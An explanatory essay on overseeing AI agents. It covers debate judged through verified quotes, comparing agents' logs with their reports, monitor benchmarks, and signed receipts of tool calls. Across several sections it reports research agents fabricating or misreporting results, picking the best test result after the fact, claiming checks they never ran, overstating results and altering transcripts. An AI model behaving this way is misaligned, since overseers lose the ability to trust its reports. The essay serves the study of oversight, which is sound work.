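In debate, an opponent can supply what the first speaker left out if it notices the passage and chooses to use it. Most of the debates in the table went wrong at this step. The story often contained a sentence that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved an opposing claim, but the debater defending the correct answer failed to quote it, sometimes repeating an old quote instead. Michael and colleagues found that skilled human debaters also overlooked important evidence, in 46% of their mistaken debates. Better debaters should make fewer such errors, although a better opponent would also be harder to beat.

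Greater skill may help less with answers that are hard to support with quotes. Some answers depend on a character's tone or on something the author implies over several pages. Others depend on something that never happens. For example, a debater who says that Corrigan never offers Gorb a job has no sentence to quote. But if the claim is false, the opponent can quote the offer. A judge who knows that the opponent has read the whole story can therefore treat its failure to quote an offer as evidence that there was none.

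### Tasks with and without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate on ten question sets where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On all but one, debate was less accurate than asking the model for the answer. Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, said in an online discussion that the judge's ability mattered even on QuALITY. Debate greatly helped GPT-4-Turbo as a judge and slightly helped Claude 2.1, but showed no clear benefit for GPT-3.5.

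Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the comparison much more broadly, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the source text, and a tool verified their quotes from it. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged.

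Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate than answering alone, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

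Even on the hidden-text tasks, every judge, including the weakest, was most accurate when it could read the article rather than rely on a debate. If a judge has the time and permission, the company should probably let it read the agent's whole log. Quotes are for cases where the log is too long for the judge or contains things the judge is not allowed to see.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an agent proposes an action. The model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, and judges who heard only the model were more accurate overall than judges who also heard an opponent. But when the model chose wrongly, judges caught the mistake far more often if they heard an opponent. The better arrangement therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and for an irreversible deletion, an opponent is probably worth including.

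More recent work has made the contrast between hidden and visible evidence clearer. Elasky and Nakasako removed every speech from debates on coding and reasoning problems, leaving the judge with only the proposed answers. Verdicts were at least as accurate as with the speeches in nearly every condition, and significantly more accurate on the coding problems. The benefit over answering alone had come from seeing a strong model's answers, and the arguments added nothing measurable.

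This could hardly happen with a hidden story, because the judge learns about the story only through the debaters. Without their speeches, the judge would have only a question and two answers, the condition in which Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% and 48%.

In later experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped some pairs of models but not others. In every pair, the debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone could not explain the difference. The results suggest that debate's benefit depends on whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. A critic who has read a hidden story starts with that advantage, and so would an opponent who has read an agent's log.

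### Training debaters to win

All these debaters were ordinary models following instructions, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did this training on QuALITY in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with public weights, and first trained it to imitate transcripts from the two earlier studies. The model then debated against itself. On each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the software played out the rest of the debate from each.

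The reward r for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in the speaker's answer. Training pushed the model to prefer speech y₀ to speech y₁ with probability

σ(γr(y₀) − γr(y₁))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech led to an average confidence of 80% and the other to 60%, the target was to prefer the better speech about 80% of the time. The correct answers played no part in this. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts, because the untrained model was too easily persuaded. It had agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

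Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and their speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training. Consultants trained in a similar way became more convincing to the judge, but the judge became no more accurate. The consultants appeared to quote less as training went on, and by the end 98% of the quoted text in a consultant's second speech repeated text quoted in its first. Without an opponent to produce better evidence, a consultant apparently had little reason to look for more.

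But more quotation does not always mean better evidence. In one debate between fully trained copies about why a family is travelling together, one side argues that they want to make money. It supports this with a verified quote in which the grandfather grumbles that their model of vehicle was never any good. The debater presents this as disappointment with an investment, but the quote has almost nothing to do with why the family is travelling.

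Arnesen and colleagues also tested what the opponent contributes. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. Having consultants argue separately for each of the two answers and averaging the judge's two verdicts gave 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together gave 75%, though neither consultant had seen the other's speech. A debate with replies gave 77%. The judge was about as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates.

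Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing evidence for both answers, and rebuttal added little. This fits the other experiments with model judges, where extra rounds did not help, but it is hard to reconcile with Michael and colleagues' view that the prospect of a reply keeps debaters honest. In their human debates, 25% of the mistaken verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round. Perhaps a small model is not very good at rebuttal. Some misleading quotes, such as Corrigan's half-sentence, do need a direct reply, because an opponent who has not seen the quote may never think to quote the other half.

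For the storage dispute, the result suggests that the company could get much of the benefit by giving a second system the same log and asking it for the best case against deletion. That system might find the nightly job without reading the agent's argument. But it would have to search the log itself, because if it saw only the agent's extracts, it would have no new evidence to show the judge.

### What makes a quote work

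Verified quotes owe their success in these experiments to four properties of the task.

The story's text does not change during the debate. It also defines the facts of the story, so it cannot misreport them. If the ship has landed according to the text, then it has landed. A genuine quote can still be misleading, but it cannot be out of date, as a listing of storage volumes can.

A tool verifies each quote by searching the passage for an exact match, so persuasion cannot affect the result. This check is somewhat crude, since it rejects a fair paraphrase and accepts half a sentence. The same search would work on a log that the agent could not edit.

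**Both debaters have read the whole text.** A few thousand words fit easily into a debater's working memory, so each side can find a sentence the other left out, or refute a claim that something never happens by quoting the place where it does. Khan and colleagues leave open whether this would still work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature. Even reading every line of an agent log may not be enough, because the log contains only what the agent looked up.

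**The meaning of a quote is usually clear from its words.** A judge who knows English can see that "I wasn't buying it" expresses disbelief without help from either debater. The exceptions are answers that are hard to show by quotation, which contributed to a quarter of the mistaken debates. Lines in a log often need more explanation. A listing might describe the storage volume as "available", which a judge could take to mean that the company no longer needs it, but the word only means that the volume isn't attached to anything at that moment.

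## Research and coding agents: their reports compared with their logs

An AI agent that does research leaves a log and writes a report, and most readers see only the report. Systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them are well suited to comparing the two, because researchers can collect the logs and code along with each finished paper.

### Four flaws in automated research

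Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from an idea to a written paper without human help. They gave both systems an invented puzzle that neither could have seen in training. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether a sequence of coloured shapes is right or wrong, and the system has to train a model to predict which. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they knew what an honest result should look like.

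Luo and colleagues first tested how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which a system tests its method. A system could make its method look good by choosing easy ones. The researchers offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked for four. The only clue to difficulty was a "best previous score" for each dataset, which they had set higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the scores, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose any.

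Data leakage means letting information from the test data into training. To detect it, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A model that has learned the true rule will disagree with those labels, so without leakage it can't score much above 80% or 70%. Neither of the two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, had looked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs, three times with a perfect score. In those runs it had tested its method on only part of the data, or on data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory did this in two of its 20 runs. It gave faster training as a reason in its log, but didn't mention the change in either of the resulting papers.

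To test for metric misuse, or reporting whichever measure looks best, they defined two equally reasonable accuracy scores and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower. They found no sign that either system was hiding the lower score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the scores. When the shape-based score came first, it reported only that score in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither score and used other measures instead.

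The clearest failure was selection after the fact, or trying many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result. Luo and colleagues had each system's scoring step choose among five experiments from a project, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores and repeated the exercise. The choice should have stayed the same, because good practice keeps test data out of such decisions. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom-ranked experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward, when that experiment had the best test score and the worst training and validation scores. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

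A paper that describes only the best of five experiments may report a genuine score, but its evidence is incomplete.

### What logs add for a reviewer

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could spot these flaws. For each flaw, they collected 200 projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed every project twice, once with only the finished paper and once with the logs and code as well.

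| Flaw | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flaws caught, paper only | Flaws caught, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% |

With only the paper, the reviewer did no better overall than chance. The logs and code helped with every flaw, although the reviewer still wrongly accused 30% of the sound projects, down from 44%. A stronger model would probably make better use of the logs, but with only the paper, it would still have little evidence of discarded experiments that the paper never mentions.

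Leakage hadn't occurred naturally, so Luo and colleagues planted this flaw in the code and edited the logs to match. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. This method also guaranteed that the logs contained the evidence, whereas an agent able to alter its own log could remove that evidence.

The comparison also added logs and code at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The distinction matters because code shows only what a run would do, and a log is needed to show that the run happened and produced the reported number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release execution traces and random seeds, the starting values needed to repeat a run exactly.

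### Fabricated, misplaced and overstated results

Shah presented the findings in May 2026 at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, relaying a report from Science, Shah said that both systems had fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and had run an experiment several times but reported only the best outcome. Finding this took "a lot of sleuthing". An extract of the Science report, published by Library Learning Space (2026), describes the same conduct as "making up data" and p-hacking.

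The study itself uses milder language. It describes generated datasets that the papers failed to disclose, and suggests that the systems' internal feedback favoured quick solutions with high scores. A judge can decide whether to believe a result without settling the motive, since the log shows the substituted data either way. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told Science that the core findings were "worth taking seriously", and noted that such systems come with warnings that they need human oversight. Shah's team wants logs that show what a system tried, what failed and what it reported.

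More recent models also overstate their results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models hadn't seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Epoch AI could compare them with a known result, but a judge assessing a method with no human counterpart would have only the write-up and whatever the log contained.

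Some false numbers in a report are easier to catch than others. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, from misattributed ones, which an experiment did produce but which the paper reports for the wrong experiment, measure or run. Software like the quote checker in the story debates could catch many fabricated numbers by searching the log for them. A misattributed number would pass that search because it is in the log. To catch it, someone would have to read the surrounding lines and see which run it came from.

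Logs also contain abandoned work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) warns evaluators that an agent's record often includes several superseded versions of its code, and instructs them never to fault the final conclusion for a version the agent threw away. An opponent in a debate could make that accusation by quoting a genuine line from the log. The paper also instructs evaluators to treat a report's citation as invented if the source never appeared in any search result in the log, a check that debaters could easily adopt.

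Sun and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to speed up a series of experiments and finish with a live check of an external service. All four parts of the check passed, and the agent reported that it had verified the service. In a second run of the same task, a review tool prompted the agent to look at how the check worked. The record showed that the response had come from saved results and that the agent had sent no live requests, so it reported that the connection remained unverified. In a debate over whether the service works, the judge would need both of these genuine records, because one side would quote the four passes and the other would quote the zero live requests.

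A judge given the log may not rely on it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's narration can sway model judges even when the recorded actions and observations are unchanged.

### Searching a long log

Luo and colleagues told their reviewer which flaw to look for. Someone checking an agent's work often gets no such hint and has to notice what matters among thousands of routine lines. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well AI monitors do this. It has three parts of 100 cases each.

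SpecGAP removes requirements, 484 in all, from a software project's instructions and leaves the code unchanged. The monitor has to find choices in the code that the remaining instructions don't specify. For example, if the instructions no longer say how to score unanswered questions, the way the code scores them could reverse a ranking of models.

SilentSwap keeps each project's instructions and makes five changes to its code. The project's existing tests still pass. One change accepts answers that are similar in meaning where the instructions call for an exact match, so the score no longer measures the same thing. To confirm that each change alters the code's behaviour, Sun and colleagues wrote an extra test for it that passes on the original code and fails on the altered code. The monitor never sees these extra tests.

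FeedbackTrace uses records of real people working with coding agents. In each session, the user objected to something the agent had done, for instance by correcting it or rejecting its approach. The monitor receives the session up to just before the objection. It must name the decision that the agent should have checked with the user and cite one or two items from the log as evidence. An item is either a tool call with its result or a paragraph of the agent's reply.

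Of the three, only FeedbackTrace resembles a debater's search through an agent log. SpecGAP and SilentSwap are closer to inspecting the agent's finished work.

Each monitor worked once from the raw material and once from an organised version, which Sun and colleagues call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a log, a program groups each user request with the agent's actions and reply, and links every item to its original position. For code, it groups conditions, operations and results, and connects functions that call one another or share data. The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so a debater's arguments could not cause it to omit anything.

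The table shows the nine measures and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. All the measures run from 0 to 1.

| Part | Measure | What it rewards | Raw | Organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | Naming the missing requirements and little else | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | Asking questions that would settle the requirements found | 0.923 | 0.959 |
| SpecGAP | Localisation F1 | Pointing to the code that implements them | 0.501 | 0.569 |
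| SilentSwap | Localisation score | Pointing to exactly the lines that changed | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| SilentSwap | Localisation correctness | Finding the right place for most or all of the five changes | 0.428 | 0.570 |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | Describing the old and new behaviour exactly | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment | Naming the decision that the user later objected to | 0.480 | 0.493 |
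| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | Citing items that prove the agent made that decision | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate | Citing at least one item from the reference answer | 0.550 | 0.610 |

Sun and colleagues used fixed rules to calculate localisation F1, the localisation score and the evidence hit rate. The other six metrics depend on meaning, so two AI models graded them and the researchers averaged the grades.

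Semantic F1 gives each of the monitor's findings 1 point for a full match with a missing requirement and half a point for a partial match. If the points total w, the monitor made p findings and there were g missing requirements, then precision is P = w/p, recall is R = w/g, and the score is

2PR / (P + R)

If five requirements are missing and three of a monitor's six findings each fully match a different one, the monitor scores about 0.55. Localisation F1 uses the same formula, but the monitor earns points for naming the right file, function and lines.

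The localisation score in SilentSwap gives credit for a change only if the monitor names the right file and function. The credit depends on how far the lines the monitor points to overlap with the lines that changed, and the score is the average over the five changes. If a change covers lines 10 to 19 and the monitor points to lines 15 to 24, half of each range overlaps, so the monitor gets 0.5 for that change. Localisation correctness allows for small errors in line numbers, and is 1 for five correct places and 0.5 for three or four. Change correctness is stricter, with 1 for five exact descriptions and 0.5 for four.

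In FeedbackTrace, a monitor scores 1 for naming the same decision as the reference answer and 0.5 for naming part of it. Its evidence scores 1 if it directly proves everything necessary and 0.5 if it helps but leaves gaps.

Organising the material helped Sol most in finding altered code, where its localisation score rose from 0.464 to 0.671, but its descriptions of the changes did not improve. The benefit was smaller for logs. The evidence hit rate rose for all eight models in the study, but even the best two, Sol and Kimi K3, reached only 0.61, which means they cited nothing from the reference answer in roughly four sessions out of ten. This measure is a little strict because it gives no credit for a different item that proves the same point, but the evidence support score, which does, was no higher for either model.

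The models did worse with longer logs. The sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest had more than 326,000. Across three of the models, the average hit rate with raw logs fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 in the longest third. Organising the logs raised the rate for the longest third to 0.530. Length may not fully explain the drop, since longer sessions could also involve subtler decisions.

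Sun and colleagues traced the failures of the same three models when they used the organised material. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor had the reference evidence available every time it failed. In the two code-based parts, it had the evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures they examined. The poor choice of quotes in Khan and colleagues' debates looks like a similar problem. An opponent therefore needs the full log, but having it may not be enough.

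False alarms are another difficulty. Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that didn't. Working from raw logs, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its alarms were almost useless for distinguishing the two. A judge who knew that an opponent objected to nearly everything would have good reason to ignore its objections. GLM-5.3 was more selective, raising alarms in 46% of the first group and 36% of the second. With organised logs, its figures improved to 54% and 16%.

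An opponent in a debate has one advantage over these monitors, because it knows which action is in dispute. If the agent proposes deleting a storage volume, the opponent can search the log for mentions of that volume or of jobs that might use it. AgentMonBench doesn't show how much this would help, because its monitors had to work out which decision mattered.

Keeping better records from the start may also help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that records where its claims came from. The researchers took 50 claims from this agent and 50 from each of two others, inserted exaggerations into 25 of each set, and had auditing agents look for them. The auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's records than with the other agents' notebooks and logs, though some of the difference could have come from the claims themselves, since each agent supplied its own. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware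 Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a log of prompts, tool calls and times is "necessary, but it is not sufficient", and that a research agent should link each claim to its evidence. Such links would give both debaters a place to start, but an agent that chose its own links could direct attention away from awkward results.

### Genuine logs and false conclusions

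An experiment can run exactly as the log records and still fail to test the claim it was meant to test. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce well-known machine-learning experiments. Many evaluations of agents count an attempt as successful if the program finishes without an error. Yu and colleagues also compared each attempt with a specification of the data, methods, comparisons and measures that a faithful reproduction needs, prepared in advance from the original paper.

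Of the 30 attempts, 17 had at least one flaw:

- 16 left out some of the planned tests or comparisons.
- 6 changed the procedure without authorisation, for example by skipping a stage of training.
- 5 left out part of the core method or the comparison needed to test it.
- 4 produced a result that contradicted the original conclusion because the experiment was too small or the agent had altered it.
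- 2 saved results under names that the checking software did not recognise, which is only a formatting problem.

Some of these flaws are easy to expose with a log. One agent tried to reproduce results for PPO, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. The original claims covered continuous control, which involves finely graded movements, such as driving the joints of a simulated robot. All nine of the agent's runs on such tasks crashed. The agent still reported success at continuous control, based on CartPole, a simple game of balancing a pole by pushing a cart left or right. An opponent could refute the report by quoting the nine crashes from the log.

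A second case would be harder for a judge. The Vision Transformer is a type of image-recognition network, and the case for it depends on first training it on a very large collection of images. The agent skipped that stage and trained the network from scratch on a small dataset. Accuracy was 20 percentage points lower as a result, and an older type of network did better, the opposite of what the original paper concluded. Even if every figure in the log were genuine and the agent reported them all correctly, the experiment would be weak evidence about a network that has had the large-scale training. A judge who didn't know why the missing stage mattered could read the whole log and accept the wrong conclusion.

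Yu and colleagues' own system uses three checks, and they measured what each contributed by switching it off. The system's average score of 44.2 fell by 0.7 points without the comparison of numerical results, by 1.6 without the check that the code contained the required components, and by 5.5 without the review of whether the experiment and its results made sense as a test of the claim. The numerical comparison, which is the most mechanical check and the most like verifying a quote, contributed the least. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which checks agents' papers against their code, acknowledges a similar limit, that a paper can match its code perfectly and still rest on an unsuitable experiment.

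A debater can sometimes show that a comparison is unfair by quoting the log. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, an agent compared two ways of training a classifier and recommended the one that got 215 of 240 items right over the one that got 205. The log showed that the agent had tried 167 settings for the method it recommended and had trained the other version only once. A judge needs no special knowledge to see that this comparison was unfair, as long as someone counts the attempts and points them out.

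The agent in the storage example could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it tests its proposal by blocking access to the volume for an hour one afternoon. No service reports an error, and the agent concludes that nobody needs the data. The log would prove that the test took place and that nothing failed. But the nightly job runs at two in the morning, so the test would have come out the same whether or not the company needed the volume. A specification like Yu and colleagues' would help. If the company had required in advance that such tests last a full day, the opponent could quote that rule alongside the times in the log, and the judge could see the mismatch without knowing anything about storage. A one-day test would still miss a job that runs once a month.

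## Signed records of what a tool returned

A debater can refute an agent's report by quoting its crashed runs only if the log still shows them. The evaluation group METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found alterations, all small, in about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined. A record meant for a judge therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot alter it.

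An agent's observations often come from systems someone else runs, and it may be impossible to get the same result again. If someone other than the agent signs each result as it arrives, a judge can at least detect later changes to it.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. A judge who holds the hash of a storage listing can therefore check whether a debater later produces the same listing.

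A digital signature shows where the text came from, which a hash can't do because anyone can hash an invented listing. The signer keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check that a signature belongs to a particular message, but only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses a simpler method, HMAC, in which the same secret key makes and checks the signature. A language model can't forge receipts because it never sees the key. But a judge would need the key to check a receipt personally, and could then forge receipts. In practice, the judge would have to rely on whoever runs the checking software.

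### One tool call and its receipt

Basu's system is called NabaOS. Suppose a user asks an agent to look for emails from Alice. The model requests an email search, and the harness runs it and gets three results. The harness then creates a receipt, which contains:

- an identifier and the name of the tool
- a hash of the request and a hash of the raw output
- the number of results, and facts taken from them, such as the sender and subject
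- the time of the call and how long it took
- the signature

The harness stores the receipt and gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier. The model writes its answer and labels each factual claim with its kind of source and supporting receipt. A separate program compares the claims with the receipts, and the user sees the answer with a trust rating.

For a count such as "Alice sent you three emails", the program compares the number with the count in the receipt. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, so the program checks only that the emails it is based on exist. It accepts a claim that a search found nothing only if the receipt records zero results. It flags any claim that has no source.

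In the storage dispute, a receipt could show that a search of the job schedule returned nothing. The judge would also need to see the request, because a search for a misspelt volume name would return nothing too. The hash of the request lets the judge confirm that a debater has shown the original request.

Basu writes that changing a receipt's result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change the count from three to five without invalidating the signature. A checker that had kept the raw output could catch this by checking it against its hash and recounting the results. It would be simpler to sign the count and the facts as well.

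### How well receipts catch false claims

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent answers in four languages, 1,200 with planted errors and 600 without. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers, adding about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best alternative, a classifier that looked for suspicious features in the text, detected 68% and raised false alarms on 10%.

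| Planted error | Detected by NabaOS |
|---|---|
| Citing a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Saying a search found nothing when it had results | 91.3% |
| Misreporting a fact from a result | 89.1% |
| Misreporting the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Citing a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The test contained 200 errors of each type, so these rates imply an overall figure of about 87%, a little below the 91% that Basu reports.

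Of the claims that NabaOS rated "fully verified", 98.7% were correct. Most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned wrong data, which the harness then signed. A misleading paraphrase can also go undetected, because receipts record only counts and selected facts.

NabaOS partly depends on the model's cooperation. Claude supplied the required labels about 92% of the time, and models with public weights did so about 85% of the time. The system treats unlabeled answers as having no source. A dishonest model could label every inference as a direct result. A debater would have a motive to do this, but its opponent would be just as motivated to point it out.

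Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) tested a similar system on 60 answers from agents making live tool calls, some of which had been made to fail. The system caught 25 of the 26 answers that claimed an action the receipts did not support, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Much of the difficulty is working out which action a sentence refers to. Debaters could avoid some of that difficulty by citing receipts directly, as they cite quotes from a story.

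Maxwell's design also keeps the signing key in a separate process, so that neither the agent nor the tools can read it. Each receipt shows whether the call succeeded, ran and failed, or was rejected by the tool before running. The protection holds only if every tool call passes through the signing process, because an agent that could also run commands directly could act without leaving a receipt.

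### Who signs

Both systems keep the signing key on the agent operator's side. That may satisfy the company that owns the storage volume, because it runs the harness and mainly wants protection from the agent. A customer or regulator judging the same dispute would have to consider whether the company had changed the record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) makes this objection to Basu's receipts and proposes that the outside service receiving the agent's request sign the record instead.

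In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with hashes of the request and response, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log that permits additions but no deletions. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28, not counting network delays. Computing time is therefore unlikely to prevent adoption, but Figuera acknowledges that no services have adopted the protocol and that they currently have little reason to.

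With Sello, the cloud provider would sign a receipt for the listing of storage volumes, so neither the agent nor the company could alter the listing unnoticed. The receipt contains only hashes, so a debater would still have to produce the listing for the judge to check against them. The provider could also sign a false receipt. If an action involved several services, comparing their receipts might reveal the false one, but Figuera doesn't guarantee this.

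A service can sign only for the requests it receives. If the agent read the job schedule in another company's system, the cloud provider's receipts would not show it. The harness is less independent, but it can record every call that passes through it, so a judge may want receipts from both.

A third option uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer in which even the machine's operator cannot alter a running program. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use one in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* to prove that an agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter. The hardware hashes the program when it loads. When the program produces an answer, the hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the input and answer. Anyone can compute the expected program hash from the public source code and compare it with the signed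 one.

The same method could show that an unmodified harness had recorded a tool result. Jin and colleagues tested the check by changing the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer, and it caught all 210 changes. Answers and filtering took 34% longer on average, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one without the protection. The judge has to trust the cloud provider or chip maker to measure the program correctly and protect the key. The program must also have no flaw that lets the agent run its own commands inside the protected area. The judge must also decide whether to trust the outside services the program contacts.

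*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compares such hardware with notarised web transcripts, in which a third party, the notary, certifies what a website sent over an encrypted connection. The website doesn't have to change anything, so this method is easier to adopt than Sello. Notarised calls typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. The agent's operator can still withhold unfavourable transcripts.

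| Who signs | What a valid signature shows | Whom the judge must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | The harness recorded this request and result | Whoever runs the harness and holds the key |
| The outside service | The service received this request and gave this response | The service, and whoever vouches for its verification key |
| Trusted hardware | This program produced this output from this input | The chip maker or cloud provider, the program's code and any service it contacted |
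| A notary | The website sent this response | The notary and the website |

All four methods in the table rely on the source to report information correctly. If the cloud provider's listing is wrong, all four will produce a valid record of a wrong listing. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify and audit agents, adds that trusted hardware runs whatever code it receives and an audit trail records whatever the agent does, so neither can show that the agent's purpose was legitimate.

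### Signed extracts and verified quotes

A full listing may be too long for the judge, or may contain details the judge shouldn't see. A hash tree lets a debater reveal one line and prove that it belongs to the signed listing. The signer hashes each line, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains, and signs only that final hash. The debater shows the line and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The judge uses these to recompute the final hash, then checks the signature. For a million lines, the proof needs about 20 neighbouring hashes.

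Maxwell's system arranges its receipts in such a tree. In a test with 200 receipts, the software accepted every genuine receipt and rejected every altered one. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes systems that reveal even less. They can prove a statement about one field of a website's response, such as that an age is above 18, without revealing the age or the rest of the response.

A signed extract is like a verified quote in that software confirms an exact match, whatever the debaters argue. Checking a quote requires the whole story, but a judge can check a signed extract without access to the rest of the listing or the company's account. The signer decides how to divide the record. If the smallest unit is a line, a debater can't cut a line in half, as one could with Corrigan's remark about cleverness. The debater can still leave out the next line.

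Connecting an extract to the claim it supposedly supports takes more work. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie each claim in an agent's answer to an exact passage by recording the document, the passage's position, its wording and its hash. The receipt also includes a hash of the steps that led to the answer, which lets a checker detect when a valid citation from one run has been attached to a claim from another. Their checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 such swaps. Hu and colleagues, like Basu, assume that the software recording the run is honest.

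They then tampered with receipts in ordinary ways, such as changing the wording, shifting positions and reordering events, and the checker rejected all 144 altered receipts. But it accepted all 16 receipts that paired a genuine passage with a claim the passage didn't support, because its test required only half the claim's words to appear in the passage. By that test, the line "the nightly job is active" supports the claim "the nightly job is not active". A stricter test that looked for contradictions wrongly accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs. Judging whether evidence supports a claim still takes interpretation, and a debater's opponent can help with that.

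Signatures are of limited help in showing that a set of records is complete. Figuera notes that a log operator could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and every check on the ten would succeed. To guard against this, the operator could sign a statement that the results are complete, the owner could download the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. Maxwell's system numbers the entries and links each to the one before, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. These measures can reveal withheld records, but not searches the agent never ran.

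### Oracles and confidential evidence

In the theory of debate, an oracle is an outside source that answers queries, such as a person, a database or a laboratory experiment. Proofs about debate often assume that the judge, like the debaters, can query the oracle. In the circuit game, Bob points to one faulty step in Alice's work and the judge checks it. If the step is an answer that Alice attributes to an oracle, the judge can send the oracle the same query.

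This assumption fails in the storage dispute, where the judge can't log in to the company's account. Even a judge who could log in might not be allowed to see everything the query reveals. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether a judge who can query the oracle can verify a claim without learning the confidential data behind it.

They describe the claim as a public computation D that may query an oracle f. The public input is x, and the confidential data is w, which they call the witness. An AI system, the prover, knows w and wants to convince a verifier that

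there is a w such that Dᶠ(x, w) = 1

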